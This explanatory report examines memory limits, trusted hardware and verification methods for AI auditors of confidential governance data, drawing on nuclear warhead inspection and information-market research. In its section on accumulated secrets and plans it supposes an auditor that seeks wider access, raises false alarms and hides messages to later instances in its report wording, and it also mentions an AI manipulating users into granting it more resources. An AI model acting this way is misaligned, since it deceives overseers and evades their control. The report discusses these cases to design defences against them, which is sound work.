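# Statelessness and memory limits for AI systems that handle sensitive governance information

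## What an AI system can retain, and the limits proposed for sensitive governance work

An AI system is stateless if nothing from one task can affect what it does in another. Researchers have proposed statelessness as a safeguard for governance-support AI, meaning systems that inspect, audit, monitor or arbitrate for a regulator, a treaty body or the parties to an agreement. These systems have to read confidential material to do their job, and the owners of that material want assurance that the systems will not keep it.

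A human inspector who walks through a weapons plant remembers what she saw, and no procedure can erase that memory. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that software may be different, because programmers can write code that neither remembers nor transmits anything the job does not require, and every party can check that code byte by byte. This argument is convincing for ordinary programs but applies only partly to large language models, whose behaviour depends on weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Two governments can confirm that they are looking at the same weights, but neither can work out what the model will do by reading them. The proposals below therefore mostly restrict what surrounds the model.

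### A monthly audit

Suppose a laboratory has agreed with a regulator never to use more than 100 units of computing power to train any one model. At the end of each month, an AI auditor reads the laboratory's compute records, which list each job's project name, running time and number of chips. It then reports whether the laboratory kept to the limit. A competitor could learn from those records, for example, which ideas the laboratory has dropped and how large its next model will be. The laboratory therefore wants the auditor to report the result without disclosing the records. In this arrangement, the laboratory is the prover, the party under inspection, and the regulator is the verifier, the party that wants to know whether the prover complies.

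Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes nearly this arrangement under the name "confidential monitoring and verification". Forethought is a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. In the sketch, organisation A wants to prove something about its work to organisation B, so the two jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through all of A's data and asks for anything that seems important and missing. It reports its answers to both organisations, along with how satisfied it is that it had proper access and that nobody tried to distort its conclusions. The auditor's servers then delete A's data.

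Confidential monitoring is meant to enable deals that require sharing highly sensitive information, according to Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), the series that includes this sketch. Forethought ranks it last among six technologies, ordered roughly from most to least achievable with present tools, and expects the really useful versions to need very high reliability. In the basic version, A has to trust that the data has been deleted. Only "more ambitious" versions would give A reasons to believe that the hardware cannot retain the data.

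### Where information survives a task

A promise to delete data is of little use until someone has listed what must be deleted. After the March audit, traces of the laboratory's records could remain in six kinds of places.

An obvious place for an AI system to retain information is its context, the text available to the model while it works, including its instructions, the records, and its own output so far. Clearing the context removes the records from the instance, the running copy of the model that did the job, but the systems around the instance may still hold them.

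To process a prompt, a model computes intermediate results called key-value states, which a provider can cache so that a later request with the same opening skips the computation. OpenAI says in its prompt caching guide that it stores these states, not the text itself. On its recent models, a cached opening stays available for at least 30 minutes by default, or 12 hours if the customer pays more. OpenAI also warns of "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits a guess at an earlier prompt and checks whether the service treats it as cached. The whole opening must match, and on recent models it must be at least 1,024 tokens (word fragments) long, so nobody will guess a free-form memo this way. A standard compliance form with one unknown figure looks more exposed. Customers can reduce the risk by giving each user a separate cache key or, on recent models, by turning off cache writing for a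 request.

The operator may also keep logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or others from harm. Approved customers can get zero data retention, a service term under which the provider keeps no copy of requests and answers after processing. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this term for particular models and customers, with notice.

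Files and memory stores last longest. An auditor that works through a long set of records may save notes, upload documents or build a searchable index. On OpenAI's service, uploaded files, stored conversations and search indexes generally remain until the customer deletes them. For one family of features, OpenAI removes the objects from its servers 30 days after the customer requests deletion. If the auditor sends part of a record to an outside tool, the tool's owner, not the regulator or OpenAI, sets the retention terms.

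A model's weights can also store information. Answering questions doesn't change them, but fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, does, and it can leave pieces of that data in the model. Since March 2023, OpenAI's policy has been not to train on data that customers send through its API unless they opt in. A laboratory whose records interest foreign intelligence services would probably want safeguards beyond this policy.

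Traces can also remain in hardware. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) treat statelessness as one of the properties a model needs before strangers can trust it with their data. They point out that the protected modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips include no mechanism to guarantee it. To ensure statelessness, an operator has to isolate the machine and turn it off and on between jobs, which is expensive.

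### Four limits, and what they restrict

The usual proposal combines four limits. No single one of them covers all six places.

| Limit | What it covers in the monthly audit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral instances: the operator shuts down each running copy and erases its state when the task ends | The March instance, its context and its temporary files | Copies in logs or in stores outside the instance |
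| Context deletion: the operator erases the context and every working copy of it | The records as the auditor read them, plus caches and logs | Notes that the auditor saved as separate files |
| No persistent memory: the system has no store that it can write to in one task and read in a later one | Notes, uploaded files and indexes carried from March to April | Records that people keep, including the auditor's own reports |
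| No fine-tuning on inspected data | The weights | Everything outside the weights |

None of the proposed limits specifically addresses hardware traces. Context deletion covers them if the operator takes "every working copy" literally and cycles the power, but many operators will not do this.

None of the four reduces the model's capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a system's capabilities from its affordances, the resources and opportunities its surroundings give it to act on the world, and from its permissions, the actions it is authorised to take. A system with no access to email infrastructure cannot send email, however well it writes. A memory ban works the same way. The April auditor could summarise the March records, encode them in an innocent-looking phrase or use them to build a case if it had the records and somewhere to write.

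The protection therefore depends entirely on the barrier, and one forgotten writable folder restores the system's full ability to retain information. The same work also warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances. In the audit, this could look as harmless as a request for a small notes file to speed up next month's work.

### Accumulated secrets and plans across tasks

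People support these limits for two separate reasons, and it is easy to run them together.

One risk of giving an AI auditor a memory is that it would accumulate secrets. After a year, it would hold twelve months of a laboratory's records. If it also audited the laboratory's competitors, its store would be among the most valuable targets in the industry. A burglar, a court order or a cleverly worded question could get the material out, even if the auditor was not malicious.

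The other concern is that the auditor itself might pursue plans across tasks. For example, a fault in training might lead the March instance to favour whatever widens its own access, and its records might show that officials grant more access after every alarm. With a memory, it could leave a note telling the April instance to raise another alarm. If the scheme were spread over enough months, it might never look suspicious in any single report.

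A limit can stop an AI system from passing plans between instances and still leave confidential information exposed. Suppose the operator of an AI auditor runs a fresh instance each month, gives it no memory, and keeps ordinary logs for 30 days that no instance can read. The April instance cannot pick up a plan from March through those logs, but they still contain the audited laboratory's secrets, which the operator's staff or anyone who breaks in could read.

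Suppose the operator deletes everything, including logs, but gives each new instance the previous month's published report as background. The report contains only the finding that the laboratory kept the rule, so no secret has accumulated. But if the auditor wrote that sentence freely, its choice of words can carry a message to the next instance. An output constraint, which is a fixed limit on what the system may report, narrows this channel a great deal. A bare yes or no carries only one bit, though the auditor could still answer dishonestly to send that bit to the next instance.

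Tendencies that come from training are a harder problem because every instance runs on the same weights. If a model leans towards giving large laboratories the benefit of the doubt, it will do so every month, even if its context is deleted and no messages pass between instances. Deletion does remove the part of a plan that depends on knowing what happened earlier, such as which alarm worked. This is useful, but it does not make the auditor trustworthy. Memory limits also do not stop a secret from getting out during the March audit, in the March report itself.

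### What the auditor gives up

The rule allows no more than 100 units on any one model. If the laboratory uses 60 units to train a model in March, saves it, and uses another 60 to continue training it in April, the total is 120 and the laboratory has broken the agreement. The March auditor finds 60 units and reports compliance. The April auditor has no record of March, so it also finds 60 and reports compliance.

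The regulator cannot catch this from the reports either, because two answers of "yes" do not give it a total. It could demand the actual figure for each model and add them itself, but then it would learn exactly what the laboratory wanted to hide. The auditor's lack of memory also causes smaller problems. It cannot tell that an April explanation contradicts one from March, or that it has already investigated the same false alarm twice. Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for the unbroken record that lets them rely on earlier findings, and a stateless auditor has no such record of its own.

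*The Loss of Control Playbook* concedes that restricting what a system can do also makes it less useful. In the audit, the usefulness lost is what the regulator is paying for.

### Trusted hardware, attestation and commitments

Three technical tools appear in most designs for confidential inspection. Two help the laboratory check what the auditor is, and the third restores some of the lost ability to compare one month with another.

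A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The laboratory's records go in encrypted, the chip decrypts them inside the protected area, and only the permitted output comes out. This now slows processing only modestly, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a performance loss within 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

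Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program a TEE is running. It relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file gives a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. Before releasing its records, the laboratory requests a signed statement from the auditor's chip, containing the hash of the software and model the chip has loaded. If the hash matches the one both sides agreed on, the laboratory sends the data. The match shows that the agreed program is running, but not whether that program judges fairly. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation also means sharing all of the deployment code and often proprietary libraries and models, which rules out many commercial systems.

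*Conditional Recall* describes how researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs by timing the processor's cache and watching its patterns of memory access. Harack considers today's confidential computing, as the industry calls these techniques, probably good enough for commercial models and other work of low to medium sensitivity. He would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist the United States or China. If a rival state wants the laboratory's records, a TEE on its own is weak evidence that nobody kept them.

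A cryptographic commitment fixes a record without revealing it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that one party sends or publishes a short code and can later "open" it by producing the original. If the record has changed in between, it will no longer match the code. In the audit, the laboratory would combine its March records with a long random number, hash the result and give the hash to the regulator. Without the random number, an outsider could hash every plausible version of a simple record until one matched. In April the laboratory would give the new auditor both months' records and the random number. The auditor would recalculate the March hash, confirm that the file is unchanged, add 60 to 60 and report a violation.

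No AI system retained anything, and only the laboratory stored the records. But by December a single instance would need up to twelve months of records in its context at once. For as long as that task lasted, this would recreate the accumulation that the limits were meant to prevent.

A commitment also covers only what the laboratory chose to submit, so it offers no way to check a training run that was left out of the March records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to get round this by hashing the data centre's network traffic. Taps on every wire between the data centre and the outside world would fingerprint all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint for checking in a privacy-preserving facility. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much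 as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap materials. The laboratory could still run a secret job inside the building, but if the taps worked as intended, sending the results out over those wires would leave a fingerprint that it might have to explain.

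## Nuclear warhead inspection: instruments that reveal only a yes or no

Arms-control engineers faced the laboratory's problem long before anyone proposed an AI auditor. An inspector has to measure the contents of a sealed container to find out whether it holds a real nuclear warhead, but a good measurement reveals the warhead's design. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a leak could help other countries build better weapons or help an adversary model the owner's. Partly for this reason, treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles and bombers but did not verify the dismantling of warheads. No state has yet tried to verify such dismantling under an agreement with another state, so nobody has used the devices below for their intended purpose.

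### From the detector to a coloured light

Engineers usually protect warhead secrets during inspections with an information barrier. This is a machine, operated under set procedures, that takes a secret measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. The United Kingdom and Norway began developing one together in 2007. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, giving its inspectors free access to a warhead would have breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well as British secrecy.

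Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how the device works. Radioactive materials give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a germanium detector picks up these rays through the wall of the sealed container. An electronic unit records the energies, and its software checks whether they match the material declared by the host, the country under inspection. A green light means they match, and a red light means the material is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes everything it collected.

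The partners built two prototypes from the same design, one in each country, and tested them in June 2009 on a mock weapon containing cobalt-60. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector. Both devices worked, though the test involved no real secrets. By the second report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the device could measure plutonium. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold, because a host may be willing to confirm that its plutonium is weapons grade but not to reveal the exact mixture. The partners tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, revised the analysis to improve its accuracy, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014.

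This is an attribute check, which tests fixed properties that both sides agreed on beforehand. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Measurement Systems* (2012) explains that comparing a secret quantity with a threshold can produce a result the host is willing to reveal. An attribute check suits a stateless machine because it needs no record of earlier warheads, only the thresholds, which both sides already know. Erasing the machine's memory after each measurement therefore doesn't make the next one any worse.

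The check is also rather crude, because a ratio test alone would pass a lump of weapons-grade plutonium that had never been part of a warhead. The parties could add more attributes, but *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that attributes have to describe real warheads, so the list may become sensitive.

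### A stored reference

A template check doesn't require a description of the warhead. The parties measure one warhead that they both accept as genuine, store the result as a template, and compare later warheads with it. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests choosing the first warhead at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, since a country that relies on deterrence will have put real warheads on its missiles.

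Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built the best-known device of this kind, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two small computers in a welded steel case, separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret measurement, and the "black" one communicates with the operator. They exchange signals as light through pinholes in the plate. Once classified data is present, the red computer can send only whole-number codes. The black computer looks up each code in a fixed list and displays the matching message. It cannot display a spectrum because no message on the list contains one.

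To make a template, the red computer reduces the gamma-ray spectrum to 17 numbers, one per energy band, and saves them with their statistical uncertainties on a small memory chip. For each later warhead, the computer calculates a single score for how far the new measurement differs from the template, allowing for normal variation between weapons. It confirms the warhead if the score is below 4.

The designers replaced the spectrum analyser's backup battery with a resistor and kept the red computer's working files in RAM, so that both would lose their data when the power went off. But the template has to survive so that the next warhead can be compared with it, so it stays on the memory chip, outside the computer that makes the judgement.

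That creates a new risk that someone could swap the template for a forgery between inspections. TRIS therefore signs the template with a secret key calculated from one random number supplied by the host and another by the inspector, so neither side can work out the key alone. The secret key disappears when the power goes off, but a matching public key remains, and the machine uses it to check that the template is the one it signed. The cryptographic commitment in the monthly audit protects the March records in much the same way. In both cases the memory is kept outside the machine, and someone still has to guard it with seals and a record of custody.

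### A comparison that records nothing

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to compare two warheads without measuring the design of either. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a small working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

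Their detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron can make a droplet burst into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay, so each exposure adds to the count. Suppose a tube would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing between it and the neutron source, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes this tube until it holds 500. Another tube will sit behind a denser part of the warhead and collect only 400, so the host starts it at 800. After the inspection, both tubes hold about 1,200 bubbles, the same number a fresh tube would collect with no warhead in the way.

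The inspector learns that the warhead matches the preloaded pattern, but the flat picture contains no information about its shape or composition. Random variation in the counts could also have leaked information if the counts in tubes behind dense parts varied differently from the rest. Philippe and colleagues show that with sufficiently accurate calibration and preloads, the variation from the two exposures adds up to exactly what a single exposure of 1,200 would give.

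A dishonest host could preload the tubes to match a fake, so the inspector randomly assigns the sets of tubes to the objects, one of which is a reference warhead that she trusts. With two objects and one fake, the host has an even chance of escaping detection. Slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Philippe and colleagues also calculate a case with ten objects and a 10% chance that a mismatch passes the test. A cheating host would then escape detection at most 19% of the time, and repeating the test would lower that figure.

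The demonstration used no nuclear material. The team arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood, placed seven tubes behind them and fired neutrons from one direction at one energy, ten times for each arrangement. When the cubes matched the reference, the counts were consistent with noise (p = 0.47). The test clearly detected the change when the cubes were swapped left to right, when a steel cube was added and when a steel cube was missing. The evidence was much weaker when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one (p = 0.013). Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated testing for differences this small.

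### Erasing a secret and never acquiring it

An information barrier requires the host to trust that the machine deleted every copy of its data and that none of it leaked beforehand. The preloaded tubes don't require trust in deletion, because they leave no recording of the warhead.

Hamel (2019), in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates*, argues that any system that captures a secret spectrum carries some risk of leaking it, even behind a barrier. He proposes that the host place other radioactive sources beside the warhead and a closed box of material in front of it, so that TRIS records only a scrambled mixture. TRIS may enter the room only when both the warhead and this disguise are in place, because someone who measured the disguise alone could subtract it from the mixture. Hamel offered this as a concept and left its feasibility for later work.

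In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) tested a related idea with a neutron beam and a filter of undisclosed composition. An inspector can infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter. This sets an upper limit on what the object contains, and the host can make that limit too high to be useful by choosing a thicker filter.

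These methods still require some secrecy. A preloaded tube holds a negative image of the warhead, and anyone who counted the bubbles in a full set before the inspection would learn about the warhead's design. Philippe and colleagues would therefore prepare the tubes without the inspector present and keep them under opaque covers until the exposure is over. The protection also depends on the host's honesty. If the object doesn't match the preload, its features begin to show in the final counts, which gives hosts a reason not to cheat. An honest host who made a mistake in the preload would presumably reveal information in the same way.

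### Why neither side trusts the electronics

If the host builds the instrument, the inspector may suspect a hidden routine that produces a "yes" on cue, and if the inspector builds it, the host may suspect a hidden memory or transmitter. Certification usually refers to the host's check that the instrument will not leak information, and authentication to the inspector's check that its answers are genuine.

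Sandia's designers ranked protecting secrets first and concluded that the host must supply the equipment. To reassure the inspector, TRIS can calculate a hash of its own software using a number she types in. She compares the result with one from an identical machine whose software she knows to be correct. She can also spend about ten minutes scanning the steel case, whose welds have a random crystal pattern that works as a fingerprint. Even so, *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* reports weaknesses in the first version. The spectrum analyser sat outside the protected case, and one programmable chip held data the software check did not cover. Sandia finished a second generation in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third, which keeps the red and black computers.

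Britain and Norway tried designing the inspection device jointly. Before an inspection, the host can swap out any module the inspector names, and the inspector can take the removed module away and test it. After the inspection, she may be able to examine every module except the one that processed the data, which is the one she would most like to open. The host withholds it because it isn't completely sure that the device deleted everything, as it is supposed to have done.

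The partners also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. After eight years they still called the device a research tool. Karpius and Williams (2021), in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, consider earlier American systems to have demonstrated well that secrets can be protected. In their view, the remaining task is to build a machine that does the same job and that an inspector can authenticate. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) adds that developers have not settled on a common design.

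Part of the difficulty, according to Kowitt and colleagues, is that current inspection techniques cannot rule out undeclared logic among millions of transistors about 50 nanometres across. Some researchers have therefore turned to computers from the 1980s. Kowitt's team avoided digital electronics and built a barrier from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and capacitors, each big enough to X-ray or cut open. The raw signal reaches only 15 of them. The circuit counts neutrons in two agreed time windows and shows the totals on a row of lights, while a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness masks the object. In a test, it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium with a confidence of six standard deviations.

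Kowitt and colleagues also describe a way to make tampering risky. The inspectors supply ten copies of the instrument, the host takes eight apart, and the parties use the other two interchangeably. If the inspectors had tampered with two copies, the chance that both would escape disassembly is 1 in 45. The method assumes that taking a copy apart would expose the tampering, which is much more plausible for a resistor than for a modern processor. The researchers acknowledge that someone could still substitute a part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, its cables or its power supply.

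### What carries over to a language model

The monthly audit could use the division between the red and black computers almost unchanged. The language model would read the laboratory's records on one side and could send only a number to the other, where a short, ordinary program would translate 1 as "complied", 2 as "did not comply", 3 as "records incomplete" and 4 as "access refused". With four possible messages, the regulator learns at most two bits a month from the code, whatever happens inside the model. The answer would also have to be sent at a fixed time, because a delay could carry a message. The auditor could still ask the laboratory for missing files in plain English, because the laboratory already knows the information being protected.

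The methods for establishing trust in the equipment transfer less well to AI systems. *Design Guidelines for Authentication* (Geelhood, 2001) recommends simple hardware with no extra functions and a minimal operating system or none. TRIS kept its application programs on one-megabyte chips. A large language model has billions of weights and many abilities that an audit doesn't need, and it runs on processors with tens of billions of transistors. An inspector can check that the model's hash matches an approved copy, as with TRIS, but she has no copy that she knows to be correct. Taking apart eight copies out of ten would not help either, because that procedure catches tampering that affects only some copies, and a tendency from training is in all of them.

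Zero-knowledge inspection has an even narrower reach. It works because inspectors can check whether a warhead matches the reference by adding two neutron exposures together. The audit has no set of March records known to be genuine that it could compare with the laboratory's. Checking a simple limit, such as 100 units per model, takes only arithmetic, which an ordinary program can do. The audit uses a language model for questions such as whether a job labelled "evaluation" was really training, and the model has to process what the records mean to answer them.

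Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, might avoid this problem. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* applies it to a neural network that judges warhead measurements. Running a large language model over a month of records in the same way would be far more demanding. Without such a method, an AI auditor is like an information barrier in that it acquires the secret, and the secret's owner has to rely on erasure.

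The British and Norwegian treatment of the data-processing module suggests a stricter rule for such an auditor. The laboratory could keep or destroy the machine that read its records, which would protect its secrets from an outside operator without relying much on deletion. The regulator could not then examine the machine after the audit, so any evidence that an answer of "complied" was true would have to come from tests beforehand.

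## The Information Bazaar: buyer agents that forget what they do not buy

Arms-control engineers had to worry about what an inspection device remembers because a leaked warhead design is dangerous. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar paradox in ordinary trade. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until she has seen it, and once she has seen it she no longer needs to pay. A seller can hold back the details, but then the buyer will offer only what such information is worth on average. Sellers with better information then drop out, which lowers the average.

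Contracts help only a little, because someone who shares an idea under a non-disclosure agreement has to notice that the other side misused it and then prove it in court. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Once he had revealed his clock to officials, he could no longer threaten to withhold the design. They kept changing the conditions for his reward, and he waited forty years for it.

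Treaty inspection poses the same problem, because a state that opens its records to a human inspector cannot make her unlearn them if the treaty collapses a month later. The main difference is that a buyer keeps the information it buys, while an inspector should keep only the finding. In the monthly audit, this means forgetting every compute record, as a buyer agent forgets information it does not buy.

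The owner could instead prove selected facts about the secret without showing it, as in attribute checks on warheads. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know which facts to ask for. Someone shopping for a forklift might ask for proof that a thing can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but an elephant also fits that description. Confirming even one fact can also reveal a lot. During the Second World War, rival programmes would have learned which approaches to drop from confirmation that the Americans had achieved a controlled chain reaction. Stephenson and colleagues would rather let an AI agent see everything and then forget what it does not buy.

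### A simulated market for research papers

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the first test of this idea with language models. Its simulated market, the Information Bazaar, sold passages from 725 research papers about language models. A formula set the prices based on the citations of each paper's first author.

A buyer agent starts with a question and a budget. It posts a request on a bulletin board, and vendor agents reply with offers. Each offer contains the full text of the passage and its price. A human buyer could read the text and remember it without paying. Ranking software narrows the offers to three, and a language model reads those and decides which to buy. The simulator pays the vendors of the accepted passages and erases the rejected ones from the agent's memory. The agent can ask follow-up questions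 if it has money left, then writes an answer using only what it bought.

The researchers had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, write a question for each passage, then filtered the questions down to 110. The passage used to write each question, which they call the gold passage, should answer it, so they could check whether an agent had picked the right one.

One test offered each model the gold passage and two others for each of 30 questions. The model saw either the full text or only the titles of the paper and section. With the full text, Llama 2 bought the gold passage alone about 18% more often, GPT-4 about 17% and GPT-3.5 about 5%. Llama 2 also bought the gold passage together with others 13% less often, so much of its gain probably came from no longer buying passages it didn't need.

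Inspection helped in the full market too. GPT-4, acting as judge, tended to prefer answers from Llama 2 agents that could read information before buying it, especially when the agents spent more. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once an agent had spent about 50 credits. Two people who graded a sample of 50 comparisons agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other.

When Rahaman and colleagues offered GPT-3.5 two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, it often bought both. It stopped when prompted to write an argument between one character who wanted the best information and another who wanted to save money. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes when one of the two rewordings cost more. In another test, Llama 2 seemed to avoid very cheap passages, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality.

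The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 2 favoured the last of three, GPT-3.5 was biased against the first, and GPT-4 was slightly biased against the last. The test used only ten questions, and all three models are now old. But a laboratory may be able to choose the order in which an auditor reads its files, so anyone building an auditor should repeat the test on the model they plan to use.

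The experiment did not test forgetting itself. The simulator enforced the erasure, and the researchers never had an agent try to smuggle out a rejected passage or tried to recover one afterwards. The papers were already public, so a leak would have harmed nobody. A real market would have to erase the argument over what to buy as well as the rejected passages. In the example that Rahaman and colleagues print, the two arguing characters describe all three passages on offer, including the two that the agent turns down.

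### Sellers choose what to show

A buyer who can inspect an offer still doesn't know what the seller left out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. The seller knows one fact that would raise her estimate to 40% and another that would then bring it down to 20%. If the seller's reward depends on how much the information seems to improve her forecast, showing only the first fact earns twice as much as showing both under the paper's scoring rule. A laboratory could do the same by showing the auditor a job labelled "evaluation" and leaving out the file that reveals it as training.

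The proposed remedy is to let the buyer's agent go back to the market for information about the offers themselves. This works only if the agent forgets at the right time. Suppose someone is choosing between raw legumes (toxic), rice (mildly unhealthy) and boiled legumes (the best option). She can learn that legumes are toxic and, separately, that boiling removes the toxins. If she uses the fact about boiling only to decide what other information to buy, and has forgotten it by dinner, she eats rice instead of boiled legumes.

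Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let the agent keep everything it has bought until it makes the final decision. An auditor may similarly understand a file from the morning only after reading another in the afternoon, so the operator should wait until after the verdict to delete the records.

### Games in which a player can forget

In *Conditional Recall*, Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun study what changes when everybody knows that a player can forget. Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they did or knew. In this paper, a player can take an imaginary pill, X, that erases chosen memories. Formally, the pill merges information sets, which are groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart. A buyer who has read two different secrets on two different days could tell those days apart before taking the pill, but afterward she can't,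 so she has to act the same way in both.

The player remembers taking the pill but cannot recover what it erased. The pill is useful because the other players also see her take it. They know she can no longer act on the secret, so they may be willing to show it to her in the first place. In Arrow's problem, the buyer could pay a third party, read the information and get a refund only after taking the pill.

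One example of single-use information resembles arms control. Two states might avoid a war if they agreed on who would win it, but the evidence includes military plans that would help the other side. Schlegel and Sun suggest that each state send a general to inspect the other's base, negotiate a settlement and then forget what they saw. They give no payoffs for this game, so the version below uses invented numbers, and it has only one state send a general.

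States A and B both claim territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. A would win 70% of the time and knows it, so it expects 70 − 20 = 50 from fighting and will not settle for less. B wrongly thinks it would win 75% of the time, so it demands at least 55. The demands add up to 105, which is more than the territory is worth, so the states go to war.

If B's general could inspect A's base, she would learn that B's real chance of winning is 30%. Both states would then do better by dividing the territory 70 to 30 than by fighting at those odds. But she would also learn A's plans. If these raised B's chance to 60%, B could expect 60 − 20 = 40 from an attack, which is better than a share of 30.

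| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| A keeps its base closed and they fight | 50 | 10 |
| B's general remembers the plans and B attacks | 20 | 40 |
| B's general forgets the plans and they divide the territory | 70 | 30 |

Without the pill, A keeps its base closed, because 50 is better than 20. With the pill, A opens it and both states gain. B loses the chance to use the plans, but A would never have given it that chance. The general must still remember the odds. If she forgot those too, B would again expect to win 75% of the time and would reject the settlement. Similarly, an audit must keep the verdict when it deletes the records.

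A must also believe that the forgetting is real. If A thinks the chance of this is *q*, opening the base is worth 70*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which is more than 50 only if *q* is above 60%. If a leak would leave A with −100 instead of 20, *q* has to be above about 88%. A therefore needs stronger evidence of deletion when a leak would do more damage.

Forgetting can also benefit the player who forgets. *Conditional Recall* gives the example of a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer will pay is the same both days and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day charges 0.30 that day. She raises the price to 0.60 on the second day if the customer bought on the first, and otherwise leaves it at 0.30.

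Customers anticipate this, so only those willing to pay at least 0.60 buy on the first day. They make up 40% of customers and pay 0.90 over the two days. Another 30% wait and pay 0.30 on the second day, and the rest never buy. The shopkeeper's average revenue per customer is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.45. If she forgets the customer overnight, she charges 0.50 each day and half of all customers buy on both days, so her average revenue is 0.50.

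A regulator might face the same problem if it tightens next year's limit for any laboratory that easily meets this year's, because laboratories will then hide how easily they met it. An auditor that forgets the details could get more honest records from them.

### When the secure environment can fail

People cannot forget an invention on demand. Stephenson and colleagues instead have AI agents negotiate for the inventor and the investor inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). If both agents accept a deal, the investor gets the invention and the inventor gets the money. If either refuses, the environment deletes the session. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's help and 40 without it. An inventor who fears theft reveals nothing and gets 40. Under their bargaining rule, the protected agents agree on a price of 70, which leaves the investor with 30.

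Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret can be before this protection stops working. They divide the secret among several TEE providers so that *k* of them would have to collude to reconstruct it. Let ω be the secret's value, *p* the chance that someone detects the collusion and *C* the penalty for each provider. Collusion does not pay as long as

(1 − *p*) × ω / *k* ≤ *p* × *C*.

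In Stephenson and colleagues' example, any three of five providers could reconstruct the secret, and the chance of catching them is about 4.4%. With a penalty of $7.5 billion, roughly what a provider would lose if its confidential computing business collapsed, the limit is about $1 billion. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, which the researchers call somewhat ad hoc.

Above the limit, the inventor can reveal only part of the invention and still make a sale. Partial disclosure doesn't work for inspection, because an auditor that sees only the less valuable half of the compute records cannot determine whether the laboratory complied. The formula also assumes that the thieves are companies with revenue to lose, and a foreign intelligence service has none. Lost revenue is therefore a weak deterrent for theft of state secrets, so proposals to protect them have to rely on hardware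 that makes retention difficult.

The agents also have to respond sensibly to evidence that the environment is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent in 2,000 runs, while another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the invention it revealed. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an environment without a TEE. It rose to 0.45 when the prompt merely claimed there was a TEE, and to 0.47 when a software tool also reported that the hardware had passed its check. When the tool reported a failure, the average fell to 0.09.

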